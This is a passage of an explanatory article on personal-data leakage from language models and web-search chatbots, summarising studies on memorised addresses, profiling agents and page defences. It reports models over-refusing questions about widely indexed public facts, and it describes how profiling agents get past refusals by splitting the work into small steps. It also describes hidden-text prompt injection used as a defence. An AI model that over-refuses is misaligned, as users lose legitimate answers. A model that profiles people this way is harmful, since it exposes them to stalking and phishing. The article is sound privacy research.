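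This favours memory as the explanation for GPT-3.5's success only if the fine-tuning worked, and the score of zero after a hundred examples suggests that something went wrong with it. In Li and colleagues' test, the chat version of the same model got eight of the 88 frequent addresses right with no fine-tuning.

### Removing the data

In Makhlouf and colleagues' tests, the 20% of addresses that appeared 14 or more times accounted for 83% of those recovered. They recommend keeping repeated personal information in training data to a minimum, and this result suggests developers should start there.

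Ordinary deduplication may not do this. Nasr and colleagues tested versions of Pythia trained on a deduplicated copy of the Pile, and these produced slightly more memorized text than the standard versions (0.58% of tokens compared with 0.45% at 1.4 billion parameters). These figures cover all kinds of text, not just personal data, but a signature at the bottom of hundreds of different emails would survive a filter that removes only duplicate documents. A developer would need to search for the addresses and phone numbers directly.

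After training, a developer can try to edit the model so that it no longer produces a particular person's data. Luo and colleagues point out that researchers have applied such edits to leaked addresses without checking whether the model had memorized them. If it had guessed an address from a name, there may be no stored record to remove. Nazare and colleagues cite earlier work in which a fact deleted in English could usually still be recovered in Spanish or Chinese. They suspect that editing removes the link to one language and leaves a shared representation intact, though they haven't tested this. The GPT-2 experiments are another reason for caution, since a few examples recovered some addresses that the model no longer gave when asked.

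How easily someone can extract the data also matters in European law. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, set out a test for anonymous AI models in Opinion 28/2024. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract that data from it directly or obtain it through queries, even by accident. The version of ChatGPT that Nasr and colleagues studied in 2023 would probably have failed. It is less clear how the test applies to an address that a model correctly guesses from someone's name.

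## What changes when the chatbot can search the web?

A chatbot connected to a search engine can find a person's address on a live web page, even if its model never memorized that address. Li and colleagues tested this with the New Bing, which often answered plain questions about people's contact details, so they didn't need a jailbreak. They typed every question by hand on the website and opened a new session each time so earlier answers couldn't affect later ones.

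Some questions asked about a named person, as with ChatGPT, and the answers would be useful to a stalker. Others asked for a list of people at an organisation and their email addresses, which would be useful to a spammer.

| Question | Data | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Named person | Professors' email addresses | 47 of 50 (94%) |
| Named person | Professors' phone numbers | 24 of 50 (48%) |
| Named person | Frequent Enron addresses | 17 of 20 (85%) |
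| Named person | Infrequent Enron addresses | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| List of people | Addresses at two universities | 14 of 21 (67%) |
| List of people | Addresses at enron.com | 21 of 21 (100%) |
| List of people | Addresses at other domains in the Enron emails | 3 of 10 (30%) |

ChatGPT had got 4% of the professors' email addresses right, and none of their phone numbers.

The list results appear to give the share of the New Bing's entries that were correct, so they don't show how many people at each organisation it missed. When the researchers asked for longer lists, the later entries were more often repeated or wrong. Influential academics were more likely to appear with the right address.

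One professor had written "[at]" instead of the @ sign in an email address, a common way to hide addresses from programs that harvest them. The New Bing found the disguised address and rewrote it in the normal format when the researchers asked.

### Search or memory?

Li and colleagues suspect that the search engine accounts for most of this success. The websites the New Bing suggested closely matched those from an ordinary Bing search, and for the professors, it found their own pages and gave the email addresses listed there. Some of the correct answers were personal email addresses outside the university's domain, which a model could not have worked out from a person's name and the university's address format.

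The Enron results are harder to attribute to search, because the New Bing found only pages that store the archive's files, where most of the names and addresses were not directly readable. It still recovered 17 of the 20 frequent addresses, but only three of the 20 infrequent ones. Enron's firstname.lastname pattern probably explains much of that gap. The pattern may also explain the gap for ChatGPT, and perhaps the perfect score on the enron.com list.

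The samples were also small, and three correct answers out of 20 are compatible with a true success rate of about 5% to 36%. The professors came from only five computer science departments, and academics tend to publish their contact details so that strangers can reach them. The tests covered one product over seven weeks of 2023, and the researchers had no version of it with the search engine switched off.

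### The same model with and without search

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Profiling for Pennies*. They asked chatbots to profile 30 consenting researchers, all first authors at a recent computer science conference, and supplied only each person's name and main affiliation. People then checked every fact in the replies.

| Model | Refusals without search | Refusals with search | Correct facts without search | Correct facts with search |
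|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10% | 0% | 0% | 70.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.8% |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 70% | 0% | 0% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 96.7% | 0% | 0% | 8.2% |

Without search, GPT-4o answered for 27 of the 30 people but got nothing right, so refusals don't explain why their data stayed private. The model either had not learned the facts or could not connect them with the names. With search, seven in ten of the details it gave were correct. This comparison used the same people and the same model, so it is much better evidence for the effect of search than the difference between ChatGPT's and the New Bing's results.

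Search helped the other three models far less, even though none of them refused a request when they could search. Only 5% to 17% of the web addresses they gave were working links to the right person, compared with 78% for GPT-4o.

In *When LLMs Go Online*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test, targeting computer science professors at ten leading universities. They gave each model only the university's name and asked it to list the professors there, then find each one's email address, phone number, office and personal web page. They compared models without web access, models that could read only the short excerpts on a search results page, and models that could also open pages and follow links.

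GPT-4o did best when it could open pages. It found 570 professors and got the right email address for 95.9% of them and phone number for 71.4%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 612 and got 94.6% of their email addresses and 62.4% of their phone numbers right. These percentages cover only the professors each model found, and an answer counted if any of five replies was correct, so they resemble Hit@5 more than accuracy. Search excerpts alone were much less useful for phone numbers and offices because they often mixed up the details of several professors.

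Claude listed more professors without the web than with it, but only 795 of its 1,384 names were correct. Students were harder to find because they publish less about themselves. Only the models that could open web pages found many students, mostly through the websites of the professors those students worked for.

Kim and colleagues also noticed that web access made models less likely to refuse. When asked to write social media posts as if by named professors, GPT-4o and Claude refused some requests without search but wrote a post for every professor with it. Neither team tested why this happens. Web access may make the task look more like summarising web pages than disclosing personal information.

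### Can public data leak?

One could object that the New Bing leaked nothing, because anyone could have found the professors' pages with an ordinary search. Li and colleagues themselves describe the results as "publicly available and not private". The objection is strong for a single work address, since the professor put it online so that people could write to them.

The usual reply is that language models make the data cheaper to collect. Website layouts differ, so somebody must write and maintain a separate version of a traditional address-harvesting program for each site. A language model can read unfamiliar pages. In Kim and colleagues' test, the models that used only search excerpts averaged 9.1 seconds and 2.2 cents per professor. The more accurate models that opened pages presumably cost more, but the study gives no figure for them.

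Someone who has an email address can use the same tools to write to its owner. Kim and colleagues gave models the email addresses of 60 volunteers and had the models write phishing emails, which try to trick the reader into clicking a harmful link. In a survey, twice as many volunteers said they would click when GPT-4o could look them up online first as when it couldn't.

Combining public facts can also reveal something that nobody published. Chen, Zhang and colleagues built an agent, a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out a series of steps. It searches repeatedly for information about a person and combines what it finds. One volunteer had posted from cafes near work on weekdays, from another city at weekends, and from expensive restaurants in both. The agent used these posts to infer the volunteer's weekly journey, where their family lived and roughly how much they could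 afford to spend. The volunteer confirmed that these inferences were correct.

The table compares the agent with human experts on the 30 conference authors.

| | Facts per person | Correct | Time per person | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93.1% | 21 minutes | 3.3% |
| Agent using GPT-4o | 70 | 92.4% | 5 minutes | 30% |
| Human experts | 15 | 100% | 18 minutes | not applicable |

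A profile cost less than $3 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The human experts made no mistakes, so the agent's advantage was that it collected more. The authors chose researchers partly because so much about them is online, so these results are close to a worst case. But the agent did about as well on 30 volunteers from a wider range of occupations, finding 68 facts per person in six minutes. The volunteers checked the facts and confirmed 92.3%. Three-quarters of the volunteers discovered information that somebody had published without their consent.

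The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains how a chatbot's web search can violate privacy even when every source is public. Under this theory, privacy depends on whether information is passed on in ways that fit the setting where people shared it. Whether it fits depends on whom the information is about, who passes it on, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is passed on.

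Suppose the Northfield Institute puts Marta Ellison's work number on its staff page so that clients can call her. A client who finds it through a chatbot is using it as intended. But if a stranger combines the number with the timetable of Ellison's running club to work out when she leaves the office, the information has reached a different recipient on different terms, even though both pages are public.

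The theory doesn't settle which uses are appropriate, and people disagree about that. Chen, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 60 people, who rated conclusions drawn from several sources as more invasive than facts stated on one page. Their answers on whether investigating someone's public information was an invasion of privacy ranged from "not an invasion" to "severe invasion".

The objection is weakest when search links a name to something that person shared anonymously. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* tested this kind of linking, and *AgentDoxx* (2026) extends it to 1,250 anonymised interviews about people's work. The researchers used language models with web search and found 43 matches (3.4%) that held up after several rounds of checking. The dataset doesn't include the real identities, so they couldn't confirm the matches or count the ones they missed. They have since built 822 artificial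 interviews based on known people, so that results can be scored exactly.

People outside the laboratory have complained too. Chen, Zhang and colleagues describe a social media post about AI search tools compiling information on students, which drew more than 2,000 comments. They also describe cases of these tools still showing people's details, including phone numbers, after the original posts had been deleted. The researchers reported the problems to the platforms, and only one indicated that it meant to fix them.

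### Can a chatbot refuse to look someone up?

OpenAI's rule against giving out private information applies even when the information is already online, and some products refuse to search for people. Gemini 1.5 Flash refused every request for contact details in Kim and colleagues' test, with or without web access. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused the task for all 30 profiles when Chen, Zhang and colleagues used Google's deep research mode, which searches many pages and writes a report.

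But the same Gemini 2.5 Pro refused none of the 30 when it had ordinary search and time to reason, and only one when it ran inside the researchers' agent. The agent divides the work into small steps, such as rating a search result or extracting facts from a page, and no single step looks much like a request to profile someone.

The researchers then added an instruction telling the models to refuse privacy-related tasks. They tested this on four models at four stages of the agent's work, with 389 to 586 requests per stage. GPT-4o refused 6.9% of the requests at one stage, and every other refusal rate was zero. A refusal rule can work in a finished product that receives the whole request, but it offers little protection against someone who builds their own agent from the same model.

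Refusals also make the chatbot less useful. *ToolSmith* (2026) reports that GPT-5 declined questions such as who was in a photograph or where a researcher worked, even when the answer was a widely indexed fact about a public figure. On some tests of search agents, these refusals lowered its score below those of two much smaller open models.

Newer models have replaced nearly all the ones in these experiments. Search agents are probably more accurate now than these results suggest, and they may refuse requests more or less often.

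### Can people protect their own pages?

The professor who wrote "[at]" instead of "@" was relying on a defence that works against simple programs. *Evaluating LLM-based Personal Information Extraction and Countermeasures* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2024) tested several such defences on 100 artificial personal web pages. The table shows how often GPT-4 and a regular expression, a simple pattern-matching rule, extracted the right email address.

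| Defence | GPT-4 | Regular expression |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Writing "AT" and "DOT" for the symbols | 98% | 0% |
| Hiding the address behind a link | 99% | 100% |
| Replacing the name in the address with a placeholder | 81% | 0% |
| Adding hidden text with a false address | 0% | 99% |

Results were similar on real web pages. Of 100 professors at four American universities, 34 had replaced symbols in their email addresses, and GPT-4 still got 97% of those right. Turning the address into an image barely helped either, because some models can read images.

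The hidden text was an instruction to ignore what came before, followed by false details. It matched the background colour, so a visitor would not see it, but a model reading the page's text would. Combining the hidden text with a placeholder for the name stopped every method Liu and colleagues tried.

They judged the defence robust even against attackers who knew about it, but in their own tests on Google's PaLM 2, one of seven standard protections against injected instructions raised the share of correct email addresses from zero to 48%. A screenshot of the page would leave out the hidden text, and a blind visitor's screen reader might read it aloud.

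Chen, Zhang and colleagues tried versions of the defence against their agent in 2026, and these worked at most 0.23% of the time. Their models were newer than those Liu and colleagues used. Their agent also checks each page against information it already has, whereas Liu and colleagues asked for one piece of information from one page. Either difference could explain the result, but people shouldn't rely on hidden text to protect them now.

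Kim and colleagues suggest two other measures, though they tested neither. Chatbots could obey robots.txt, a file that lists the pages on a website that automated programs should not visit. This depends on the cooperation of whoever runs the search tool, and an attacker with their own agent can ignore the file. Websites could also show false details until a visitor clicks to reveal the real ones, but this might not stop an agent that can click buttons.

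To reduce the personal data a chatbot can find, Chen, Zhang and colleagues recommend that publishers leave out full names where they aren't needed, avoid linking a person's accounts without permission, and remove hidden data from files. Of the 49 PDFs their agent collected in one run, 15 named the author in that hidden data, and seven of 49 images still contained details such as the camera model or location.

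The researchers also helped some volunteers ask websites to erase their personal information, using the agent's report to show where it appeared. The sites removed the original pages, and the copies elsewhere disappeared too. This didn't require retraining a model, but each volunteer first had to know which pages to ask about.
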